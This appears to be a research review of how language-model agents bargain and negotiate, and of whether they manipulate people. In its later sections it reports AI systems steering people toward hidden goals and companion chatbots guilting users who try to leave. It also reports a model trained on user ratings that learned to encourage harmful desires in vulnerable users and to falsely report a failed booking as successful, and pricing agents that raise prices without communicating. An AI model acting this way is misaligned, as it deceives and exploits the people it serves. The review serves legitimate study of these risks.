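The most capable models were also the slowest, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the least capable. They seem to have used the extra offers to search for a better contract. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much surplus is lost to delay. If each round after the first destroys 10% of the surplus, the strongest models' 98.9% shrinks to roughly 78% and the weakest models' 91.0% to roughly 76%. If each round destroys more than about 15%, the weakest models keep more of the surplus, despite agreeing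 to worse contracts, because they finish sooner. These figures are rough because they are calculated from average lengths. Software can exchange three offers in seconds, and the study uses its delay costs as a stress test, not as an estimate of companies' actual losses.

Capable models also avoided the loss-making contracts that the weakest ones sometimes accepted. This protects a client even when it adds nothing to the total surplus, because a contract can create a large surplus and still leave one party with a loss.

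### The stronger model is not always the one that gains

Models that created more value did not reliably keep more of it. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, how they split the value depended heavily on which company had made the model.

| Provider | Average buyer's share | Range across its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 53–91% |

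Alibaba's leading model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to leading models from the other two companies. Google's kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Cosentino and colleagues also found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models conceded a lot as the seller in a different kind of negotiation. A company that chooses a sales agent by its general ability could therefore end up with one that designs good contracts but keeps little of the surplus they create.

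Project Deal compared two models from one company, so it couldn't show this. In the supply-contract study, the stronger model within a single family also tended to do better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the surplus, while the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%.

Language had some effect on these splits. When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two stronger models shifted in the sellers' favor. Conversation evidently helped GPT-5-mini's sellers or hurt its buyers, but this comparison doesn't show which messages were responsible.

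### Choosing an agent when everyone else is choosing too

An agent that takes a lot from weak counterparts may do badly once other people adopt agents like it. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) studies this with a meta-game in which each player's only choice is which agent will bargain for them. The agents then divide a set of items that each side values differently. The paper uses the results to estimate which mixtures of agents are stable, meaning that no player could do better by switching agents.

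Suppose there are only two agents, Firm and Flexible, with these average payoffs:

| Your agent | Against Firm | Against Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 | 70 |
| Flexible | 20 | 50 |

If everyone else uses Flexible, switching to Firm raises your earnings from 50 to 70. But two Firm agents never agree, so Firm becomes less attractive as it spreads. The mixture is stable when half the population uses each agent, since both then earn an average of 35. Everyone would earn 50 if nobody used Firm. A tournament against Flexible opponents would rank Firm first but would not show this loss.

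Smithline and colleagues tested nine versions of language models along with simpler programs, and scored them against the stable mixtures. They measured regret, which is how much a player loses by not using the best available agent. If a third agent earned 30 in the example above, its regret would be 5. They also measured welfare, the total value the parties received, and envy-freeness, which holds when neither side would rather have the other's items.

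In this test, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit. Being hard to exploit probably went together with good results for the pair because the items were worth different amounts to each side, so an agent could protect its own score and help its counterpart by giving up what it valued least.

The Gemini and Claude models did poorly against a rigid program called Tough. More detailed strategic instructions reduced blatant mistakes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing an agent now, but a stubborn agent can still easily exploit one that bargains well with reasonable counterparts.

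### When both effects occur at once

The weaker side gains from a stronger counterpart if its share of the new total is worth more than its share of the old one. Suppose a manufacturer makes a product for $4 a unit, and a shop can sell up to 100 units at $10 each. Two clumsy agents agree on 60 units and split the $360 surplus equally, so each side gets $180. The shop then buys a better agent, which finds that selling 100 units would create a surplus of $600.

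- If the better agent leaves the manufacturer 35% of the surplus, the manufacturer gets $210. Its share has fallen, but it is $30 better off.
- If it leaves the manufacturer 25%, the manufacturer gets $150 and is $30 worse off, even though the deal as a whole is far better.

The manufacturer breaks even at 30%. In a negotiation over price alone, a stronger agent can create value only by closing deals that would otherwise have failed, as warmer agents did in the MIT competition.

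The figures from the supply-contract study suggest that the margin between gaining and losing from a stronger counterpart is often narrow. When the buyer changed from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, the seller's share fell from 64.8% to 62.1%, so the seller gains only if the change raises the total value by more than about 4%. Replacing a pair of the weakest models with a pair of the strongest raised the total by about 9%, so upgrading one side might raise it enough to roughly offset the seller's smaller share. But a seller whose share falls from 50% to 40% needs the total to grow by 25% to break even, which is more than the weakest models left unclaimed.

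In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for both effects across more than 30 models and 5,000 games. Groups of up to ten agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable models created more joint value and also extracted more from weaker counterparts. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Differences in ability disrupted the treaty negotiations less than the other two games.

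Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results, so someone with a weaker agent can't count on catching up by paying for more reasoning time.

Two well-matched agents can also create value for their clients at someone else's expense. Baronchelli describes work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents built on language models came to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. Small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. The firms using such agents would all profit from the higher prices their customers paid.

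People without an agent may lose before any bargaining starts. Baronchelli also cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which assistants chose between comparable goods, some described by people and some by models. The assistants favored the model-written descriptions more than human evaluators did. A seller who wrote their own bicycle listing could lose the sale to a similar bicycle at the same price and never learn that they could have negotiated.

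## Does the influence work on people?

Most of the bargaining results so far come from models facing other models, and people may react differently. GPT-5's 60% share against business students is an exception, but it only measures the price the students got and doesn't show whether the model's wording affected them. Studies of people interacting with models often include either paid bargaining or conversation, but not both.

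### Bargaining with GPT-5.4 for money

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka bargained in real time with either another person or GPT-5.4. In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second refused, she made a counteroffer, and if the first refused that, he made a final offer. If she refused the final offer, both got nothing. Each new offer after the first also cut the value of the first player's points to 60% and the second player's to 40%. The researchers paid each participant 40 yen per point for one round picked at random.

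Almost nobody made an opening offer as low as 16 points, though that should be enough if both players cared only about money. In the final stage, the first player could keep all 100 points. That prospect is worth 60 points to him one stage earlier, so the second player would have to offer him 60 then and could keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to her at the start, so she should accept an opening offer of 16.

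| | Person with person | Person with GPT-5.4 | Person with GPT-5.4, linked payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Deal rate | 91.5% | 98.1% | 100% |

People offered the model about 3.5 points less than they offered another person, but they accepted its unequal offers just as readily.

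GPT-5.4 did little to exploit anyone. It opened with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. When it refused a person's opening offer, its counteroffer gave the person 58 or 59 points on average. That left the model about 42, which the delay reduced to about 17. In 40 of its 41 refusals, it turned down an offer worth more to it than the deal it then proposed.

In the linked-payment condition, Fu and colleagues told participants that their payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. In fact, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving what a model in the same role had earned against someone else. Acceptance of unequal offers rose to 97.6%, which the researchers attribute to concern for the person who would receive the model's earnings. Self-interest could also explain the increase, because a participant who expected an even chance of getting this model's share would see an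 offer of 40 as an even chance of 40 or 60 and have little reason to refuse.

The stakes were real, but the players exchanged only numbers. The experiment therefore shows how people treat a machine that makes offers, but it does not test whether the machine's words can influence them.

Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, came closer to an ordinary negotiation. They ran two laboratory experiments with business students and one online with professional negotiators, all of whom played suppliers and chatted with a buyer built on ChatGPT. The chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when told to be competitive, but suppliers trusted it more, were more satisfied and were keener to deal with it again when it was told to be collaborative.

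The suppliers also matched the competitive chatbot's language more closely, which suggests that they responded to pressure with insistent language. The competitive chatbot still got the better price. In the MIT competition between agents, instructions to be dominant had little effect on value claimed in most negotiations, so tournaments between models may be a poor guide to what works on people. However, the instruction may have changed the chatbot's bids as well as its tone, as in those tournaments.

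Another result suggests that a model can get better terms without persuasive language. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers and models played suppliers. The outcomes mostly resembled those between people. But the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, with no conversation.

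### When people know the counterpart is a machine

People may treat an agent worse simply because they know it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, using a game with 2,234 people and no AI players. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. Each player saw the others labelled as human or AI but didn't know their own label.

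In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. The difference began with the opening offers, where human-labelled players facing one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI were also left out of deals slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

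Some groups read that the AI acted independently, and others read that it acted for a person. The gap was £0.160 for the first groups and £0.148 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who sends an agent to bargain could therefore get a worse deal even if the agent plays exactly as they would.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found a similar reaction when ChatGPT actually made decisions for someone. Their main experiment had 2,905 participants. In the ultimatum game, people offered about 6% less when they knew that ChatGPT would decide whether to accept. In a game where one player can entrust money to another, 62% trusted ChatGPT, compared with 74% who trusted a person. Tailoring ChatGPT to the preferences of the person it represented did not restore offers or trust.

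The loss disappeared when people couldn't tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. This gives anyone who uses an agent a reason to hide it, and participants handed over slightly more decisions when the other side wouldn't know (41% versus 38%). Hiding an agent may be harder in conversation, because separate raters could distinguish the model's decisions from people's only when they also read the written reasons.

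An agent's manner and its users' country may also matter. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) reports that people trust an AI agent less when it seems cold. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in two simple games. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with people, while the Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people. Yet Fu and colleagues' participants, also in Japan, offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered people, so the game matters as well as the country.

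### A model with a hidden goal

The largest study of manipulation itself is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind researchers tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each country had separate experiments on public policy, finance and health.

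Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects.

The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

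- In explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- In non-explicit steering, the model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions also told it not to invent facts or deceive the participant.
- In the control condition, participants turned over cards with arguments that favored one side, and did not talk to a model.

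Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterward, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or consulting an adviser. They could also give up some of their bonus to support a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try a supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed the money was at stake when they made their choices.

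Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often the model used manipulative cues and whether participants changed their beliefs or choices. A second language model checked each of the first's replies in the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when the first model was given only the goal.

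For the second measure, the researchers called a belief strengthened if it moved further in the direction it already leaned, and flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the model's side.

| Domain | Model compared with cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | More strengthened and flipped beliefs, and more people investing their bonus | More strengthened beliefs, but no clear difference in flipped beliefs or investing |
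| Public policy | Greater effect on every measure except donations | No clear difference |
| Health | More flipped beliefs with explicit steering, but fewer strengthened beliefs with non-explicit steering | More flipped beliefs |

Some of the model's advantage over the cards may come from honest persuasion rather than manipulation, since a conversation can answer a participant's questions and explain how a fund works. Comparing the two versions of the model comes closer to isolating the effect of the manipulative cues. In the policy experiments, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with such cues but had no clear effect on what people believed or did.

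The size of the effects also depended on where participants lived. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom. An agent's effect on American customers may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on Indian ones.

A smaller study also found that added tactics made little difference. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical choices with an AI agent. Some agents tried to help, some secretly promoted a harmful option, and some did the same with the help of a list of psychological tactics. In purchasing decisions, participants shifted toward harmful options about 60% of the time with either kind of manipulative agent. For the helpful agent, the paper gives two figures, 28% and 36%. Most participants found the manipulative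 agents helpful.

In both studies, the model acted as an adviser with a hidden goal. In a negotiation, by contrast, a buyer knows that the seller wants a high price and may discount what the seller says. The participants also could not make counteroffers and had no surplus to divide with the model. These studies show that a model can steer people who expect help, which is a different task from getting a concession from someone who expects to haggle.

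### Why the mixed correlations matter

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues occurred in the conversations that changed people's minds. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behavior, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs.

These results suggest that a company would get a misleading estimate of an agent's influence by counting the manipulative cues in its messages before release, because not every cue makes a model more persuasive. An agent that occasionally makes customers doubt other sources might change more minds than one that often appeals to guilt, which might put them off. Frequent cues would still matter to anyone who thinks it is wrong to try to manipulate people, even unsuccessfully.

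However, the correlations don't show that appeals to guilt fail, because a model might use them mainly on people who are resisting. Suppose an appeal to guilt makes any person 10 percentage points more likely to be persuaded, and the model talks to 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn ones.

| | Persuaded without a guilt appeal | Persuaded with a guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded people | 54 of 90 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
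| Stubborn people | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 56 of 110 (51%) | 23 of 90 (26%) |

The appeal helps with both groups, but the conversations that contain it succeed half as often because the model uses it mostly on stubborn people. A model that detects resistance and responds to it well could therefore produce a negative correlation. Akbulut and colleagues treat their correlations as exploratory and did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. To learn a cue's effect, researchers would have to randomize when the model uses it.

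### Keeping people who say goodbye

A buyer who says he will think about it is signalling that he may leave, and the seller's reply may decide whether he does. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied a similar moment in apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot.

Researchers tested six apps by having GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, then recording the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave no manipulative replies.

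De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, chose one of three ways to say goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
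| Chatbot says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Chatbot says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Chatbot demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Chatbot has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five replies kept people longer than the polite farewell, but staying longer did not mean they enjoyed it. The "one more thing" reply worked largely by making people curious. Anger also led people to write more, often to object. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. A shop that kept a hesitant buyer talking this way might lose their future business.

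This is the clearest evidence that a manipulative reply to a conversational signal can change what people do. But a goodbye is about the easiest signal to detect, and the researchers could find goodbyes in old conversations with a list of 60 phrases. The experiment gave every participant the reply at the same moment, so it shows that the wording mattered, but not whether "one more thing" worked better after a goodbye than it would have earlier. Participants also gave up only a minute or two of their time, whereas a seller would need them to spend money.

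### Training on users' approval

The companion apps used the same kinds of tactic on anyone who said goodbye. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model could learn to treat susceptible users differently. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users.

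In one setting, users told the model about a harmful desire, such as wanting to take drugs again. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% rated encouragement higher. After training, the model encouraged the desire in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It identified these users from their background information, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot in the main version of the experiment. Williams and colleagues found that the targeting also occurred without those descriptions.

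Here a model captured a cue about an individual and exploited it, although nobody had told it to. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change because the model behaved normally with nearly everyone.

In another setting, closer to a commercial transaction, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned through training to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip.

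The model had the background information from the start, and the conversations about harmful desires had only one exchange. It therefore learned to recognize a type of user rather than follow a person's changing mood. The users were also simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real people would fall for the tactics.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. This supports the earlier warning about training on approval, but it doesn't confirm that deployed models single out susceptible users, since the flattery was widespread.

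### How to test whether reading a person adds anything

Models can produce manipulative cues, sometimes without being told to, and some of these cues change what people do. None of these experiments shows that an agent gains more by responding to a person's signals turn by turn than by using the same tactics on everyone.

To find out, researchers could have people sell an item to a buying agent for real money. A fixed formula would set the agent's bids from the prices alone, so that only its messages differed between three groups:

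| Group | What the agent adds to its bids |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Plain wording |
| Borrowed timing | Appeals at the same points as in another seller's negotiation |
| Own timing | The same kinds and number of appeals, timed to this seller's hesitation, hurry or warmth |

Suppose the average price is $90 in the neutral group and $86 in both the borrowed-timing and own-timing groups. Then the appeals save the buyer $4, and reading the seller saves nothing more. If the average is instead $86 with borrowed timing and $82 with own timing, reading the seller saves another $4.

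Vaccaro and Curhan suggest comparing how people and models respond to the same agent. They also propose using large numbers of negotiations between agents to explore the possibilities, and smaller samples of people to correct the results. Here, these negotiations between agents could help researchers choose which appeals to test on people.

Experiments of this kind can be run outside the laboratory. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* registers a trial with 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese secondhand marketplace. Its outcomes include deal rates and final prices, which could show whether AI assistance helps buyers. To test timing as well, researchers would need to vary when the messages arrive.

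With borrowed timing, an appeal copied from another negotiation may sound out of place, so own timing could work better simply because its messages make more sense. Researchers could reduce this problem by using short, true remarks that fit at any point, such as a reminder that the buyer is also considering another item.

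## Do the failures come from the models, their training or the tests?

When a model gives a buyer the car interior he wants and gets nothing in return, it may be unable to plan the trade, or its training may have made it too agreeable. The test may also have made it look worse than it is.

### How a model could learn to agree

Developers usually train a chatbot in at least three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this last stage teaches the model to agree, a habit researchers call sycophancy.

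The habit could easily carry over into a negotiation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses software that passes the counterpart's messages to the model as if a user had written them. A buyer's "that's above my budget" then looks like a complaint from someone the model is supposed to help.

The evidence is mixed on which stage of training causes sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work attributing it to preference training is mostly observational. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every saved stage of fully open models and found that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), preference training can still pass sycophancy from one model to another, even when the training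 data contain no overt examples. These findings are compatible, since preference training could spread sycophancy that began earlier. However, they concern agreement in conversations with users, and Albayaydh and Zhao say their own experiments don't test whether sycophancy causes concessions.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pre-trained models with versions of the same models that had been through the later stages of training. Both versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games. The pre-trained version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining over a sum of money and 25 of 26 in price negotiation. In the first round, before the players had any history, the further-trained version predicted better.

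Shapira and colleagues suggest that the later training leads models to predict behavior that people approve of, while real players bluff, retaliate and return favors. If so, training for helpfulness may make a model worse at capturing how a negotiation develops and less likely to exploit what it captures. But the study tested only prediction, and a model that predicts people badly might still bargain well.

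### Training a model to hold out, then to close

If training causes the weakness, different training should be able to fix it. Bergemann and colleagues tried this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first fine-tuned the models on negotiations DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then used reinforcement learning. Each model negotiated repeatedly with GPT-4.1, a program scored every attempt, and training made the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

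Imitating the examples roughly doubled the models' surplus share in completed deals but lowered the deal rate in most conditions. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate, but the surplus share fell back to about where it started. The table shows two cases against GPT-4.1. The surplus figures count failed talks as zero.

| | Before training | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
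| 8B buyer: deal rate | 53.5% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| 8B buyer: surplus | 12% | 28% | 14% |
| 14B seller: deal rate | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller: surplus | 38% | At most 34% | 40% |

Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the score. The main part of the score was the model's share of the surplus if it closed a deal within its limit, and zero otherwise. Suppose a seller with a limit of $60 gets a final offer of $50. She scores zero whether she accepts or refuses, even though accepting loses her $10. If the offer were $62, accepting would score slightly more than zero. Closing a deal therefore never scores worse than walking away, and a model that loses track of its limit is not penalized.

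The 8B seller's mistakes fit this account. When no deal made sense, it still sold to o3-mini in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after training on the examples and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller almost never did so at any stage.

The explanation works less well for the lost surplus. For the 14B seller, closing nearly every deal at a 40% share yields more on average than closing half of them at 68%, so reinforcement learning had its intended effect. But it halved the 8B buyer's share without closing any more deals. Another part of the score may have contributed, because a buyer who accepts the first offer avoids its penalties. It deducted points when a model accepted an offer worse than one it had already refused, or proposed terms worse than ones its counterpart had already refused.

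*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* separates a sensible refusal from a bad purchase by scoring walking away as zero and paying more than the budget as negative. Training with this score raised the 30-billion-parameter buyer's deal rate from 73% to 92% and its share in completed deals from 24% to 84%. The buyer broke its budget in about 10% of negotiations before training and almost never afterward.

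That buyer also went through a phase like the one Bergemann and colleagues observed. It learned to open very low, lost many deals and then raised its opening bids. With further training, it opened low again but closed about 90% of possible deals. In one example, the buyer had $56 to spend on a $70 beauty product. Before training, it opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56, while after training it opened at $10 and paid $30.

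The two projects used different models, roles and opponents, so the better-designed score may not fully explain the better result. But together they show that developers can train a model to concede less, and that a badly designed score can undo the improvement.

### Telling a model what counts as a good deal

A model may also bargain badly because nobody has told it how to weigh a low price against getting the right product. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark with nine market settings. One is a plain sale. In the other eight, the parties may mislead each other, and some of these also have a monopoly seller, payment by installments or a seller with a bad reputation. Four of the eight offer several products instead of one.

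The researchers had 180 people compare pairs of negotiations and choose the better one. They used these choices to set the weights in MERIT, a score for buyers:

MERIT = 1.01 × (*W* − *P*) / (*W* − *C*) + 0.88 × (*A* − *P*) / (*A* − *C*) + 1.10 × *M*

*W* is the most the buyer will pay, *P* is the price, *C* is the seller's cost and *A* is the seller's first asking price. *M* measures how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted, with 1 for a perfect match. MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit alone did, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.68 on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5.

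Oh and colleagues then used MERIT as feedback in the buyer's prompt. One buyer with a $500 limit faced an asking price of $550. It inferred from the seller's concessions that the seller's cost was probably near $400, and calculated that a price of $450 would score 0.5 on the first term and 0.67 on the second. With a perfect match, the total would be about 2.20. The model turned its estimate of the seller's cost into a number that could guide its next bid, whereas the give-and-ask template in the car sale produced no such benefit.

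With this feedback, six fairly recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised their average in single-product markets from 1.58 to 1.75. Their deal rate stayed at about 96%, so they were getting better deals, at least as measured by MERIT. Among older models, some of the improvement came only from closing more often. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 1.14 to 1.45 as its deal rate rose from 73% to 97%. But if failed talks count as zero, its average per completed deal fell slightly, from about 1.57 to 1.49.

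The researchers also fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that people had preferred. Its average rose from 0.99 to 1.46 in markets with several products but hardly changed in markets with one.

Some of these gains are unsurprising, because the prompt told models about the score researchers used to grade them. MERIT also favors agreement. A buyer who spends its whole limit on the right product still earns more than 1.10 points, while one who walks away earns none. The project improved only buyers, so it can't show whether similar feedback would help the sellers who conceded too much in the car sale.

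### Failures that the software created

Some failures come from the test. Albayaydh and Zhao had two copies of a model divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One copy earned 2 points per unit of good A and 1 per unit of good B, and the other earned the reverse. If each copy takes all of the good that earns it more, they earn 400 points together. An even split of both goods earns 300.

In free conversation, Llama 3.1 8B at first seemed to reach agreement only 70% of the time. After the researchers corrected the program that detected agreements, the rate in a new run was 90%. They then read the three conversations still marked as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. In one, the agents had settled on the numbers but never wrote "ACCEPT", the word the program searched for. Counting both raises the agreement rate to about 97%.

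Deal quality was a more genuine weakness. In free conversation, the deals that Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout completed averaged 75% and 76% of the best possible total, about what an even split would give. A fixed message format raised Scout's average to 84% but left Llama 3.1 8B's almost unchanged.

The study also ran both models through the same auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid one's true value. Scout did this in all 30 trials, and Llama 3.1 8B did it once. Software had distorted this result too. In an earlier run, Scout looked less truthful because the program took the first number in its reply as the bid instead of the last. Both models came from one developer and played only against copies of themselves, yet they behaved very differently under the same rules.

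### A ranking that changes with the game

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2024 benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Six agents negotiate over five issues in a construction project. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum demands of at least five of the six parties, including the two with vetoes.

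One finding that held up well is that an agent instructed to be greedy kept more for itself, and an agent instructed to harm another party lowered that party's score. The effect on the group was less consistent. In the original study, making one neutral party greedy cut GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 57%. In the repetition, the same change raised GPT-4o mini's rate from 55% to 80% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 85% to 95%.

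Different models looked best in different games. The table gives success rates from the repetition, with 20 runs per model and game. The last column is for a simple program that played all six parties. Each party changed randomly chosen terms in its own favor until it reached its minimum.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
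| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

With only 20 runs, a 10-point difference could easily be due to chance, but Mistral-Small's fall from 80% to 0% could not. The program beat GPT-4o mini in every game without reading any arguments, so a high success rate is weak evidence that a model understands the other parties.

Success also depended on which steps the prompt asked for, such as planning ahead or considering what others want. Across prompts, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 5% to 65% of runs, and Qwen2.5-72B in 80% to 95%. A researcher who chose the prompt that suited one model could therefore make the other look much worse.

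Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found an error in how the benchmark measured leaks of private information. If a model left out the tags around its public answer, the software showed its private notes to everyone. Missing tags caused most of the leaks in their runs, though a company would still need to prevent such leaks in an agent handling real secrets.

### Two players, one score

When two models bargain, each one's share depends partly on its opponent. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the buyer's share ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash faced o3, to 61.8%, when o3 faced DeepSeek-V3. Testing a model against a copy of itself can also hide a tendency to concede too much, as may have happened with the GPT-4o agents in the chip-trading game.

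Training can make the problem worse by fitting a model to its training partners. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against two GPT models and tested them against two buyers not used in training, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller improved its average score by 0.05 on a scale from −0.3 to 1. But it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, while other sellers of its size showed gaps of at most 0.079. Much of what it learned may work only on GPT models. EmoDistill's trained agent also did much worse against an unfamiliar, smaller counterpart.

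Using a fixed counterpart, as TERMS-Bench does, keeps changes in the second player's skill from affecting the score. Testing against several unrelated models also helps. Running a simple program in place of the tested model would show how much of the score requires skill. Tabacof and Joglekar did not include such a program, so their study can't show how well a seller would do by naming one price and waiting.

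### What typed turns leave out

Most of these tests also remove signals people use when bargaining face to face. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, the parties take turns and can use at most three commands per turn, such as sending a message, making an offer or waiting for a reply.

The simulator doesn't test how well a model handles silence, interruptions or tone of voice. Suppose the woman selling the bicycle says "$95" and the buyer says nothing for five seconds. She may take the silence for reluctance and add, "or $90 if you collect it today." A buyer in the simulator can't use silence this way because the seller doesn't act again until he has finished his turn, and a slow reply may only mean that the model had more text to generate. He also can't interrupt her, and neither can hear doubt in the other's voice.

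Separate commands for binding offers prevent the kind of misreading that spoiled Albayaydh and Zhao's first results, but they also make deliberate ambiguity harder to measure. A buyer might ask "Would you take 80?" to test a price without committing to it. A model can still write this in a message, but the usual measures of opening offers and concessions won't include it.

The parties usually have no shared past either. Someone who felt cheated by a dealer last year will bargain differently with the same dealer today. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that this omission matters, because the pre-trained models' advantage appeared only as a history built up. *Coopshift* (2026) compared models that had completed the later training with versions that had stopped after supervised fine-tuning. In three games, including one about contributing to a shared fund, the models with the later training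 cooperated more in one-off decisions but less in repeated play. In other games, the direction of the difference varied between model families. A test built on single deals could therefore make a model look more accommodating than it would be with a regular supplier.

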